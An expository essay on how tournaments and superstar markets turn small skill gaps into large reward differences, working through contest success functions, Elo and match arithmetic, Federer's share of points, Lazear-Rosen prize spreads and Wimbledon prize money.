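# How tournaments and superstar markets turn small skill gaps into large differences in reward

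## What it means for a reward to magnify a skill gap

In many contests and markets, a competitor who is slightly better than the rest earns far more. Economists have studied this pattern mainly in tournaments, which pay by finishing order, and in superstar markets, where a few sellers take most of the income. They have proposed several explanations for it and found forces that weaken it, such as luck, popularity and rivals' spending.

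On 11 September 2026, the American hurdler Ja'Kobe Tharp beat his teammate Cordell Tinch at the first Ultimate Championship in Budapest, a track meeting that awards cash instead of medals. Tharp finished in 12.94 seconds and Tinch in 12.95, a difference of less than 0.1% (Mile. A Minute., *Ingebrigtsen, Duplantis and Russell dominate in wins on Day 1 in Budapest*, 2026). Tharp won $150,000, twice Tinch's $75,000 (Pells, *Duplantis, Russell, Ingebrigtsen among those cashing in for $150K at Ultimate Championship*, 2026).

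If Tinch had run two hundredths of a second faster, he would have won $150,000 instead of $75,000. The same improvement would have earned nothing extra for Tharp, who would still have won $150,000. Does each further improvement earn a competitor more or less than the one before? And what is the answer for an AI that competes for prizes, customers or contracts and can improve by thinking more?

The question matters for AI because an operator can buy a system more thinking directly, by paying for more computing power, and has to decide when to stop. A system's output is also information that costs little to copy. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) describes the work of the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who predicted that superstars should abound in industries that produce such information.

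### The chain from resources to net reward

A competitor uses resources, such as cash, time or computing power, to gain cognition, which here means thinking ability or the computation that produces it. Cognition produces skill at a task, skill leads to a rank among rivals or a chance of reaching that rank, and the rank brings a reward. The net reward is the reward minus what the competitor spent along the way. For a hurdler, the early steps are coaching and training, and the skill is largely physical, but the steps from skill onwards are the same. The returns to cognition are the extra reward from one more unit of cognition.

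Each link can have its own curve, and the curves can offset each other. Suppose skill grows with the square root of resources, and reward grows with the square of skill. Four times the resources then bring twice the skill, and twice the skill brings four times the reward, so reward grows in proportion to resources. If reward instead grows with skill to the power 1.5, four times the resources bring only about 2.8 times the reward. In general, if skill grows as resources to the power *a*, and reward grows as skill to the power *b*, then reward grows as resources to the power *a* × *b*. Returns to resources rise only when that product is greater than 1. A market that rewards skill steeply therefore does not guarantee rising returns to resources, because they also depend on how resources turn into skill. For machines, researchers dispute the shape of the early links.

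Rank depends on luck as well as skill, and the hundredth of a second in Budapest was the gap between two performances on one evening. Suppose that Tharp is truly the slightly better hurdler and would beat Tinch in 55 races out of 100, with the two always finishing first and second. His average prize would be $116,250 and Tinch's $108,750. That $7,500 difference is a tenth of the difference between their prizes that night. A prize list can therefore have a large drop between places even when being slightly better raises an athlete's expected prize only modestly.

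### Steep schedules and rising schedules

A reward schedule can be steep, convex, or both. Suppose *R*(*s*) is the reward for skill *s*. The schedule magnifies skill gaps where it is steep (*R*′(*s*) is large), because a small difference in *s* then produces a large difference in *R*. It is convex where its slope increases (*R*″(*s*) > 0), so each step up in skill adds more reward than the last. Economists also call this rising returns. Where the slope decreases, the schedule is concave and each step up adds less than the last, which is called falling or diminishing returns. The economist Sherwin Rosen had both steepness and convexity in mind when he wrote of magnification in his 1981 account of superstars.

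The table below sets out four invented schedules over the same five levels of skill, with rewards in thousands of dollars.

| Schedule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Gain from each step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Steep but linear | 10 | 60 | 110 | 160 | 210 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Convex | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 85 | 5, 10, 20, 40 |
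| Single step at the top | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 210 | 0, 0, 0, 200 |

The steep linear schedule magnifies skill gaps more than the convex one at every point, since each step earns 50 on the steep schedule and at most 40 on the convex one. But on the steep schedule, moving from level 4 to level 5 earns the same as moving from level 1 to level 2, so a competitor has a strong reason to improve but no reason to expect the next improvement to earn more than the last. On the convex schedule each improvement earns more than the one before, although the first step earns less than it would on the plain linear schedule.

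The single-step schedule has the same total rise as the steep linear schedule, 200, but it comes in one jump. Over these five levels, each increase in skill earns at least as much as the one before it, so the schedule looks like an extreme case of convexity. If a sixth level also paid 210, the last increase in skill would earn nothing, and the schedule would no longer be convex. If we take the other runners' times as given, Tharp and Tinch faced a schedule of this shape, with Tinch just below the jump and Tharp just above it.

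Two incomes can show that rewards are steep, but showing that they are convex takes at least three. Clement's article opens with the salaries of famous entertainers, including the rock bands U2, whose members earned $69 million in a year, and Aerosmith, whose members earned $25 million. If the bands were nearly as good as each other, these figures are evidence of magnification. They don't show whether U2's next improvement would have been worth more than its last.

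### What is on the horizontal axis

Whether a prize schedule is convex depends on what the horizontal axis measures. The Budapest meeting used one prize list for all the individual events. SuperSport's *World Athletics Ultimate Champs all you need to know* lists the prizes as $150,000 for first place, then $75,000, $40,000, $25,000, $16,000, $14,000, $12,000 and $10,000 for eighth, falling by $1,000 a place to $2,000 for sixteenth. Moving up one place is worth $1,000 as far as eighth, $2,000 from there to fifth, and then $9,000, $15,000, $35,000 and $75,000 for the last four places. With rank on the horizontal axis, the schedule is therefore convex, and most of the increase in the value of a place comes near the top.

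If prize money is plotted against time instead, the shape of the curve changes from one event to the next. The gaps below come from the results in *A Mile. A Minute.* Each dollar figure is the difference in prize money divided by the difference in time.

| Final | Gap, third to second | Prize money per hundredth | Gap, second to first | Prize money per hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 110 m hurdles | 0.06 s | about $5,800 | 0.01 s | $75,000 |
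| Women's 100 m hurdles | 0.05 s | $7,000 | 0.12 s | $6,250 |
| Men's 5,000 m | 0.08 s | about $4,400 | 0.81 s | about $930 |

In the men's hurdles, the last hundredth of a second earned about thirteen times as much as each hundredth before it, so the reward curve is sharply convex. In the women's hurdles the curve is nearly straight. In the 5,000 metres, where Jakob Ingebrigtsen of Norway finished well ahead of the second man, it is concave. All three races took place on the same evening with the same prizes. These figures are rough averages, and because distance races are often tactical, their finishing times are an unreliable guide to how fast each runner could have gone. Still, because a prize list fixes the reward for each rank, the reward for each unit of skill depends on how closely the rivals are bunched.

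A third option is to plot rewards against resources spent. A hurdler near the limit of human ability probably needs more training to gain each further hundredth of a second than a novice does. If so, the same rewards will look less convex against hours of training than against race time. Resources spent is the axis that matters to a competitor deciding how much to spend.

Skill is also difficult to use as an axis because some scales measure a quantity and others only rank competitors. Seconds are a cardinal measure, so the gap between 12.94 and 12.95 is the same size as the gap between 13.00 and 13.01. Finishing places are ordinal, which means that first is better than second and second is better than third, but the two gaps may not be equal.

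Convexity has no fixed meaning when skill is measured on an ordinal scale, which only ranks competitors. The convex schedule in the earlier table has rewards of 10, 15, 25, 45 and 85 for five skill levels. If those levels are only ranks, they can be relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing the order. The steps in reward are still 5, 10, 20 and 40, but they now cover skill gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each extra unit of skill therefore earns 5, and the schedule is a straight line even though nobody's skill or pay has changed.

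Superstar theory compares the spread of talent with the spread of incomes. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, points out that testing this comparison across people requires "a credible cardinal measure of talent", which is hard to find for the entertainers he studied. He therefore worked out what the theory predicts about changes in inequality when technology lets performers reach larger audiences. He could check these predictions without measuring talent. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides, the MIT economist Autor (2026) asks students whether the enormous skew in earnings reflects a skewed distribution of ability "or something else". This broader question is hard to answer for the same reason, because ability can only be skewed on a scale that measures amounts. Where a field can only rank people, it is hard to say much more than that pay rises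 steeply with rank.

### Gross reward, net reward and rent

Tharp's $150,000 was a gross reward, before the costs of becoming a hurdler who can win it. Subtracting costs can change the shape of a reward schedule as well as lower it. In the earlier convex schedule, the rewards were 10, 15, 25, 45 and 85. If reaching those five levels costs 0, 5, 15, 35 and 75, the net reward is 10 at every level, and a competitor gains nothing by moving up even though the gross reward keeps rising.

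Adam Smith made an early version of this argument about wages. McLaughlin (2020) traces it from the *Wealth of Nations* to the twentieth century in *Sherwin Rosen*, a survey of Rosen's work. Smith held that where people can choose their occupations freely, the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs, taken as a whole, tend towards equality, because people would crowd into a plainly better trade until it no longer was. He thought pay could still differ a great deal between trades, because it has to make up for other things, including the expense of learning the trade and the risk of failing at it.

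The risk of failure is the item most relevant to contests. Suppose ten people each spend $20,000 training for a profession in which one of them will earn $200,000 and the rest nothing. The gap in their incomes is enormous, but together they have spent $200,000 and earned $200,000, so someone who enters with no idea of where they will finish should expect to break even. Some of what looks like magnification in a list of top incomes is therefore compensation for the risk of failure.

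The income left after such repayments is economic rent, meaning income above what a person or firm could earn in the next best activity. Suppose a hurdler wins $150,000 in a year, spends $50,000 on coaching, travel and treatment, and could have earned $60,000 after expenses in another sport. The net reward is $100,000 and the rent is $40,000. The better a competitor's other options, the less of any given prize is rent. Some athletes do have such options. Jon Ridgeon, chief executive of World Athletics, gave this as a reason for raising prize money, saying in *Ultimate Championship to redefine athletics with record prize fund and fan-first format* (2025) that "our most talented athletes are in demand in other sports".

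Rent is hard to separate from repayment in real data. McLaughlin describes how Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets tried to do so in 1945 by dividing the income differences among doctors, dentists and other professionals into three parts. One part compensates for training, risk and the like, another is temporary while people move between occupations, and the rest comes from lasting obstacles to free choice, such as difficulty of entry. They used the number of applicants as a clue to the size of the remainder. Doctors outnumbered dentists by about two to one in their data, but three and a half to four times as many people were trying to become doctors as dentists. McLaughlin takes this as a sign of either slow adjustment or barriers to entry. In both cases, doctors would have been earning more than repayment for their costs, and applicants were in effect competing for the excess.

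## How a small skill gap becomes a chance of winning

The applicants whom Friedman and Kuznets counted were in effect competing with one another, and in such a competition a better candidate is more likely to win but not certain to. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each competitor's chance of winning from the strength or effort of all of them. It covers only the step from skill to winning, not prizes or spending.

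### The ratio form and the difference form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in 1980 to study people who spend money to win a rent. With *n* competitors, the chance that competitor 1 wins is

*p*₁ = *s*₁ʳ / (*s*₁ʳ + *s*₂ʳ + … + *s*ₙʳ)

Here *s*₁ is the strength of competitor 1, *s*₂ that of competitor 2, and so on. The positive exponent *r* measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly the formula favours stronger competitors. Against a single rival half as strong, a competitor wins 67% of the time if *r* is 1, 80% if *r* is 2 and 97% if *r* is 5.

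Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, put forward a difference form as the alternative:

*p*₁ = exp(*k* × *s*₁) / (exp(*k* × *s*₁) + exp(*k* × *s*₂) + … + exp(*k* × *s*ₙ))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *k* is the measure of decisiveness. With one rival the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*s*₁ − *s*₂))), an S-shaped curve called the logistic. The chance of winning depends only on the gap in strength, so a competitor of strength 101 facing a rival of strength 100 has the same chance as a competitor of strength 2 facing a rival of strength 1. Under the ratio form with *r* equal to 1, the first competitor's chance is 50.2% and the second's is 66.7%.

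Hirshleifer had wars in mind as well as lobbying. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to an opponent that commits anything. He thought this unrealistic where there are refuges, information is poor or the victor gets tired. The difference form leaves the side that commits nothing some chance of winning, or some share of the spoils.

As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions*, a contest that follows the ratio form in strength also follows the difference form in the logarithm of strength, because *s*ʳ equals exp(*r* × ln *s*). The choice between the forms is therefore partly a choice of whether to plot strength or its logarithm on the horizontal axis. That can determine whether returns appear to be rising or falling, as it did for the Budapest prizes.

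### Luck sets decisiveness

Both formulas can be derived by assuming that performance depends on skill and luck, and that the best performance wins. When luck is a random amount added to each competitor's skill, the formula depends on how luck is distributed. A normal distribution gives a third formula, the probit. The extreme value distribution, which looks similar but has a longer upper tail, gives exactly the difference form. The ratio form arises when luck multiplies strength instead of adding to it.

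In this interpretation, a larger *k* means less luck. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter on models of choice, gives the variance of each competitor's luck as π² / (6*k*²). The standard deviation is therefore about 1.28 / *k*, so halving it doubles *k*, the decisiveness of the contest. When luck swamps skill, the contest is a lottery, and when luck vanishes, even the smallest skill gap is enough to win the whole prize every time.

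The best-known use of the difference form is the Elo rating in chess. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score follows the two-player logistic, with *k* equal to about 0.0058 per rating point. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. The model implies that a player's performance in a single game varies around their rating with a standard deviation of about 223 points.

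Ratings get their meaning from how officials update them. Under the rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player's rating changes after each game by the actual score minus the expected score, times a factor that is 10 for the strongest players. A strong player expected to score 64% against someone rated 100 points lower gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. If the player does score 64%, the changes cancel out on average and the gap stays the same.

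FIDE looks up the expected score in a table that differs slightly from the logistic formula. A 400-point lead gives 0.92 in the table and 0.91 in the formula, and the table treats a lead of more than 735 points as certain victory. The entries almost exactly match what normally distributed luck would produce. The difference is negligible at ordinary gaps but becomes large in big fields.

### Against one rival, returns rise until the two are level

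The table below shows a player's chance of winning as they improve, 100 points at a time, from 300 Elo points behind a rival. For simplicity, it uses the expected score as the chance of winning.

| Rating gap | Chance of winning | Gain from the next 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| −300 | 15.1% | 8.9 |
| −200 | 24.0% | 12.0 |
| −100 | 36.0% | 14.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 14.0 |
| +100 | 64.0% | 12.0 |
| +200 | 76.0% | 8.9 |
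| +300 | 84.9% | 6.0 |

The slope of the logistic curve is *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. The curve is steepest when the players are level (*p* = ½), and near that point ten rating points add about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of winning. It is convex while the player is behind and concave once the player is ahead. If there is a single fixed prize for winning, the expected prize has the same shape, so each extra rating point raises it by more than the last for the underdog and by less than the last for the favourite.

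Hirshleifer thought marginal returns to strength should stop rising at parity, arguing that an army gains enormously when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Under the ratio form, they stop rising before parity, when the chance of winning is (*r* − 1) / 2*r*. With *r* equal to 3, that chance is one third, which a competitor reaches with about 79% of the rival's strength. With *r* equal to 2, it is one quarter. With *r* equal to 1 or less, marginal returns never rise.

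### Against many rivals, returns rise for much longer

Suppose now that *n* competitors perform once and the best performance takes a single prize. All the rivals are equally good, and one competitor has a lead of *x* over each of them. It helps to measure *x* in logits, the unit of skill in which *k* equals 1. A lead of one logit gives a 73% chance against a single opponent and is worth about 174 Elo points. The difference form becomes

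*p* = exp(*x*) / (exp(*x*) + *n* − 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by *n* − 1 gives the two-player logistic again, with *x* − ln(*n* − 1) in place of *x*. Adding rivals therefore shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. Returns to skill still rise until the chance of winning reaches one half, which requires a lead of ln(*n* − 1). That lead is zero against one rival and ln 99, or about 4.6 logits (about 800 Elo points), against 99 rivals.

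| Lead over each rival (Elo points) | 1 rival | 9 rivals | 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 52.6% | 9.2% |
| 600 | 96.9% | 77.8% | 24.2% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 91.7% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 97.2% | 76.2% |

Against one rival, the first 200 points of lead add 26 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the fourth 200 add about 2. Against 99 rivals, the first 200 add about 2 and the fourth 200 add 26. A competitor who is already clearly the best in a large field can still be far from the point where further improvement starts to add less to the chance of winning.

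For any mix of rivals, equal or not, the halfway point is the logarithm of the sum of their exp terms. If the strongest rivals are far ahead of the rest, their terms make up most of that sum. If one of the 99 rivals is 800 points better than the other 98, a contestant needs a lead of about 920 points over those 98 for an even chance of winning, up from about 800 when all 99 are equal.

Whether returns to skill rise or fall depends partly on the unit used to measure skill. If strength follows the ratio form with *r* equal to 1, a competitor of strength *s* facing 99 rivals of strength 1 wins with probability *s* / (*s* + 99). Each extra unit of strength adds less to that probability than the one before, but each doubling adds more than the last until the probability reaches one half. Up to that point, returns rise for a competitor if each doubling takes the same resources, and fall if each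 extra unit does.

The other assumption is how luck is distributed. In a field of 100, somebody is likely to have a very good day, and the favourite has to beat that person. The extreme value distribution has a long upper tail, so it produces very good days fairly often. If luck is normally distributed instead, with the spread implied by FIDE's table, the lead needed for an even chance against 99 rivals drops from about 800 points to about 500. With only two players, though, the chances of winning under the two distributions differ by about one percentage point at most for gaps up to 400 points. So the finding that a larger field extends the range of rising returns looks fairly safe, but the figure of 800 looks much less so.

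### Repetition magnifies an edge and uses it up

Many contests consist of a long series of smaller ones, and luck tends to cancel out over the series. Take a best-of-five match, in which the first side to win three games wins. If the stronger side wins each game with probability *p*, it wins the match with probability

*p*³ × (1 + 3(1 − *p*) + 6(1 − *p*)²)

The three terms are the chances of winning 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2. A player with a 100-point Elo lead has a 64% chance of winning one game and a 75% chance of winning the match.

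*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, with the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, which would let it win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. The calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning, although top-level chess has many draws, and it compares ratings from separate pools of humans and machines. The match arithmetic still holds for any player who has a 94% chance of winning each game.

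The same arithmetic makes improvement less valuable for a side that is already well ahead.

| Elo lead | One game | Gain from last 100 points | Best of five | Gain from last 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 50.0% | |
| 100 | 64.0% | 14.0 | 74.9% | 24.9 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 12.0 | 90.6% | 15.7 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 8.9 | 97.3% | 6.6 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 6.0 | 99.3% | 2.1 |

The first 100 points of lead raise the chance of winning far more in the match than in a single game, while the third and fourth 100 points raise it less. In a match of 101 games, a 100-point lead would give a chance of about 99.8%, so a second 100 points would add almost nothing. As the number of games grows, the effect of skill becomes concentrated in small gaps near parity. Playing more games helps a competitor who is slightly ahead and hurts one who is slightly behind. A 300-point underdog's chance falls from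 15% in one game to under 3% in the match.

A small edge on each point matters more in a longer match. Suppose a match consists of *N* points and whoever wins more of them wins. A single point changes the result only when the others split evenly, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Across all *N* points, the effect of a small edge therefore grows in proportion to √*N*. Starting from evenly matched players, a small increase in the chance of winning each point raises the chance of winning the match by about √(2*N*/π) times as much, so making the match four times as long doubles the effect. Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026), in *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, found that this formula is accurate to within 5% for six formats in four sports, even though real scoring groups points into games and sets.

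| Format | Average points per match | Slope at parity | Share of points needed to win 80% of matches | Share needed to win 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table tennis, best of 5 | 78 | 7.3 | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Badminton | 93 | 7.9 | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| Tennis, best of 3 sets | 165 | 10.7 | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Tennis, best of 5 sets | 272 | 13.4 | 52.5% | 53.8% |

### Federer's 54%

In tennis, a small edge in points can become a large edge in matches. Roger Federer said in his June 2024 commencement speech at Dartmouth College that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth, 2024).

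Suppose a player wins every point with probability 0.54, whoever is serving. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, give the chance of winning a game, which goes to the first player with four points and a lead of two. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, it is

*p*⁴ + 4*p*⁴*q* + 10*p*⁴*q*² + 20*p*³*q*³ × *p*² / (*p*² + *q*²)

The first three terms are the chances of winning the game with the opponent on zero, one or two points. The last is the chance of reaching three points each, multiplied by the chance of then getting two points ahead. With *p* equal to 0.54, the four terms add up to 59.9%. Working through the scores of a set in the same way, with a tiebreak at six games each, gives a 76.3% chance of winning the set. The chance of winning is then 86% in a best-of-three match and 91% in a best-of-five match. An edge of 4 percentage points over an even chance on each point therefore becomes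 an edge of 36 or 41 percentage points on the match, depending on its length.

Federer's remark is close to the records, though he slightly understated his wins. Martín and his co-authors put his share of points at 54.1% in the 1,437 matches with point statistics, and his official record of 1,251 wins is about 82% of his matches. The model predicts more wins than that, 86% in best-of-three matches and 91% in best-of-five, because it applies his average share of points to every match. In reality his share was higher against weak opponents and lower against strong ones. The curve is concave above one half, so the extra points against weak opponents raised his chance of winning by less than the missing points against strong opponents lowered it. In the same model, a player who averages 54% by taking 52% of the points against half of his opponents and 56% against the other half wins about 82.5%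 of best-of-three matches.

The model also assumes that every point is an independent draw with the same odds. Martín and colleagues tested this on about 97,000 men's professional matches from 1991 to 2025. The winner took fewer points than the loser in 4.7% of matches, compared with the 4.0% expected if points were independent. Allowing for the advantage of serving removed most of the difference. A few players depart from the pattern, such as Fabio Fognini, who won 51.2% of his matches with 49.4% of the points, largely because he tended to win close sets and lose lopsided ones. But across the 328 players with at least 200 matches, the correlation between share of points and share of matches was 0.97, so the simple model captures most of what happens.

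### How decisive are real contests?

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted one model to fifteen sets of contests, from Scrabble to fights among hyenas. The model adds an extra kind of luck to the two-player difference form. With probability α a coin toss decides the contest, and otherwise the logistic curve gives each player's chance of winning. Even an infinitely good player therefore loses a fraction α/2 of contests. They measured decisiveness by β, scaled to equal the skill gap in logits between a typical pair of competitors.

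| Contest | β | Chance that the better of a typical pair wins, if α is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 66% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 73% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 76% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 81% |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 85% |

Social hierarchies were far steeper. β was a little over 4 for universities hiring each other's doctoral graduates, and in groups of captive animals it ranged from 13 for baboons to about 100 for hyenas.

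The β values depend on both the game and the range of skill among its players, so a β of 1.73 for soccer does not mean that soccer involves less chance than chess. National teams differ enormously in quality, while the chess sample contains only regular players on one website. Jerdee and Newman make the same point about elite tournaments, where β is low because everyone is strong. They also excluded draws, which were 10% to 30% of the chess and soccer results. In sports, they could not estimate α precisely, because slightly more randomness and a slightly flatter curve produce almost the same results when most opponents are evenly matched.

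Economists have a harder problem because they want to know how effort or spending changes the odds. Jia and colleagues found few studies that estimate contest functions, which they attribute partly to the fact that researchers can rarely observe effort. Researchers instead use stand-ins such as troop numbers or casualties, but these leave out things like morale and intelligence, which biases the estimates. Effort also depends on how the game or season is going. A basketball team that has secured a playoff place, or has no hope of one, may stop trying, and coaches rest their best players once a game is decided. When Jia estimated contest functions from NBA results, he excluded games in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and all games after March 31.

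Even with perfect data, the candidate formulas are hard to tell apart. A 1965 comparison found that the probit fitted three data sets considerably better than the logistic, but a 1966 comparison found that the logistic fitted all six of its data sets better. A 1983 survey concluded that separating them would take an unrealistic amount of data, and a study of the 1986 National League baseball season found very little difference between them. Jia and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, which weigh how probable the observed results are under each formula.

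The formulas give different predictions at large gaps, where contests are rare because organisers seldom match opponents so unevenly. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who looked at 199 chess games from 2022 and 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Every gap was over 600 points, where FIDE's table gives an expected score of at least 0.98, so they should have dropped about four points at most, but they dropped seven. Upsets could be somewhat more common than the normal curve predicts. The result could also come from young players whose ratings lag behind their improving play, and three extra points in 199 games could easily be chance.

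## Tournaments that pay by rank

The formulas for winning chances treat each competitor's strength as fixed, but in most contests it depends partly on how hard people train or work, which depends on the prizes. By setting the prizes, an employer or sports body can therefore influence how strong competitors become. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) works out how large the prizes should be in a model with two workers and two prizes.

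### Two workers and two prizes

Each worker's output is *q* = *μ* + *ε*. Here *μ* is effort, which Lazear and Rosen treat as an investment in skill early in a career, and *ε* is luck, which averages zero. The worker with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, however small the margin. Effort costs *C*(*μ*), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

Worker 1 wins if the rival's luck beats their own by less than their lead in effort, *μ*₁ − *μ*₂. Let *G* be the cumulative distribution of the difference in luck and *g* its density. Worker 1 then wins with probability *G*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) and expects a net reward of

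*W*₂ + (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *G*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) − *C*(*μ*₁)

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by *g*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂). The worker gains that much of the prize spread, *W*₁ − *W*₂, and pays the marginal cost *C*′(*μ*₁), so it makes sense to keep adding effort until the two are equal. The rival does the same calculation. Because both have the same costs they choose the same effort, the lead is zero, and

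(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = *C*′(*μ*)

The term *g*(0) is the density of luck at a tie, or how much one more unit of output raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are level. Under the difference form it equals *k* / 4, so it also measures decisiveness. Only the spread between the prizes appears in the equation, so adding $1,000 to both would leave effort unchanged, although it might persuade more people to enter.

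Now suppose each unit of output is worth *V* to the employer. Effort is efficient when the last unit costs exactly what it is worth, so *C*′(*μ*) = *V*. Putting that into the equation above gives the efficient prize spread:

*W*₁ − *W*₂ = *V* / *g*(0)

Employers competing for workers will bid the average prize up to the value of average output, *Vμ*. The winner then gets *Vμ* plus half the spread, and the loser *Vμ* minus half the spread. Lazear and Rosen compare this to paying each worker the value of their expected output, then having each put up a stake, with the winner taking both stakes.

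### Luck sets the size of the spread

If each worker's luck is normal with standard deviation *σ*, the difference between two workers' luck has standard deviation √2 × *σ*. The density of that difference at zero is 1 / (2*σ*√π), so the efficient spread is 2√π × *σV*, or about 3.54 × *σV*. If luck instead follows the extreme value distribution behind the difference form, the factor is about 3.12.

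Suppose a unit of output is worth $100 and *μ* units of effort cost a worker *μ*² / 4 dollars. The efficient effort is then 200 units, which costs each worker $10,000, and average pay is $20,000. The table shows the prizes, rounded to the nearest $100, for four amounts of luck.

| Standard deviation of luck (units) | Extra chance of winning from one more unit | Prize spread | Winner's prize | Loser's prize |
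|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.47 points | $21,300 | $30,600 | $9,400 |
| 80 | 0.35 points | $28,400 | $34,200 | $5,800 |
| 100 | 0.28 points | $35,400 | $37,700 | $2,300 |
| 120 | 0.24 points | $42,500 | $41,300 | −$1,300 |

In every row the two workers are equally able and work equally hard, so luck alone picks the winner. The spread doubles from the top row to the bottom because luck doubles. When luck is large, one more unit of output seldom changes who wins, so the employer has to offer a bigger spread to make that unit worth the effort. A large pay gap can therefore come from noisy results rather than a large gap in skill. Lazear and Rosen use the same reasoning to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president. The vice-president's skills don't triple that day, but the president's salary gives everyone below a reason to work.

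In every row, one more unit raises the expected reward by about $100, the same as being paid $100 per unit. Lazear and Rosen prove that paying by rank and paying per unit produce the same effort when workers are indifferent to risk. As with the Budapest hurdlers, the gap between prizes can be large even when the expected reward for improving is modest.

When a worker is ahead of or behind the rival, the expected reward for another unit is *V* × *g*(gap) / *g*(0), which is less than *V*. In the row with a standard deviation of 100, a worker 141 units ahead or behind expects about $61 from the next unit. The next unit is worth most when the two workers are level, as it is for two chess players.

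The scheme fails if luck is too small. As Lazear and Rosen put it, "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." When luck has a standard deviation of 50 units, the formula sets the loser's prize at about $11,100, while a worker who competes ends up with $10,000 on average after the cost of effort, so giving up is better. But if one worker gives up, the other can win with very little effort, which gives the first a reason to compete again, so there is no stable outcome.

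### Why anyone would pay by rank

If paying per unit works equally well, an employer needs another reason to run a tournament. One is that output can be hard to measure. A firm can count a salesperson's sales, but ranking candidates for chief executive is easier than measuring what each would add to profits.

Shared luck is another reason to pay by rank. A recession lowers every salesperson's figures but doesn't change their ranking. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compared tournaments with individual contracts for workers who dislike risk. Without shared luck, individual contracts are better for the employer, because a tournament exposes each worker to their rivals' luck as well as their own. The tournament is better when there is enough shared luck, or when there is any shared luck and enough workers.

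Workers' preference for tournaments also depends on their wealth. In numerical examples by Lazear and Rosen, workers with high outside income preferred the tournament unless luck played a large part, while poorer workers preferred to be paid per unit in all but the least risky case. If people sort themselves this way, some of the inequality in tournament occupations reflects their workers' willingness to gamble.

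### The extra jump in the final

Many sports tournaments and some careers work by elimination, so a win brings a higher prize and the right to keep competing. In *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (1985), Rosen asked which prizes would keep equally good players trying equally hard in every round.

In the final, the stake is *W*₁ − *W*₂. A player who wins a semifinal moves up from the semifinalist's prize to the runner-up's, a gain of *W*₂ − *W*₃, and also gets to play the final. That right is worth some fraction *β* of the stake in the final. An even chance of winning would make it a half, but the player also has to spend effort, so *β* is less than a half. If strength and cost both rise in proportion to effort, each finalist spends effort worth a quarter of the stake, and *β* is ¼. The stake in a semifinal is therefore

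(*W*₂ − *W*₃) + *β* × (*W*₁ − *W*₂)

Players try equally hard in both rounds when this equals *W*₁ − *W*₂, which requires *W*₂ − *W*₃ to be (1 − *β*) times the final step. By the same argument, every step before the final should be equal, and the final step should be 1 / (1 − *β*) times as large because finalists have no later round to play for. If *β* is ¼, the final step is a third larger than the others, and it is always less than double their size.

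Real prize schedules go much further. The table uses the singles prizes in Wimbledon's *The Championships 2026 Prize Money* (2026). The last column adds the value of playing on, calculated by Rosen's method for equally good players with *β* = ¼.

| Match | Loser's prize | Immediate gain from winning | Gain including the value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | £80,000 | £46,000 | £74,000 |
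| Second round | £126,000 | £59,000 | £111,000 |
| Third round | £185,000 | £115,000 | £207,000 |
| Fourth round | £300,000 | £180,000 | £369,000 |
| Quarter-final | £480,000 | £420,000 | £758,000 |
| Semifinal | £900,000 | £900,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Final | £1,800,000 | £1,800,000 | £1,800,000 |

Each win adds more prize money than the one before, so prize money is convex in matches won. The US Open follows the same pattern. Fortune (2026) lists $480,000 for reaching the last sixteen, $780,000 for the quarterfinals, $1.45 million for the semifinals, $2.8 million for the runner-up and $5.5 million for the champion. At both events, winning the final adds exactly twice as much as winning the semifinal.

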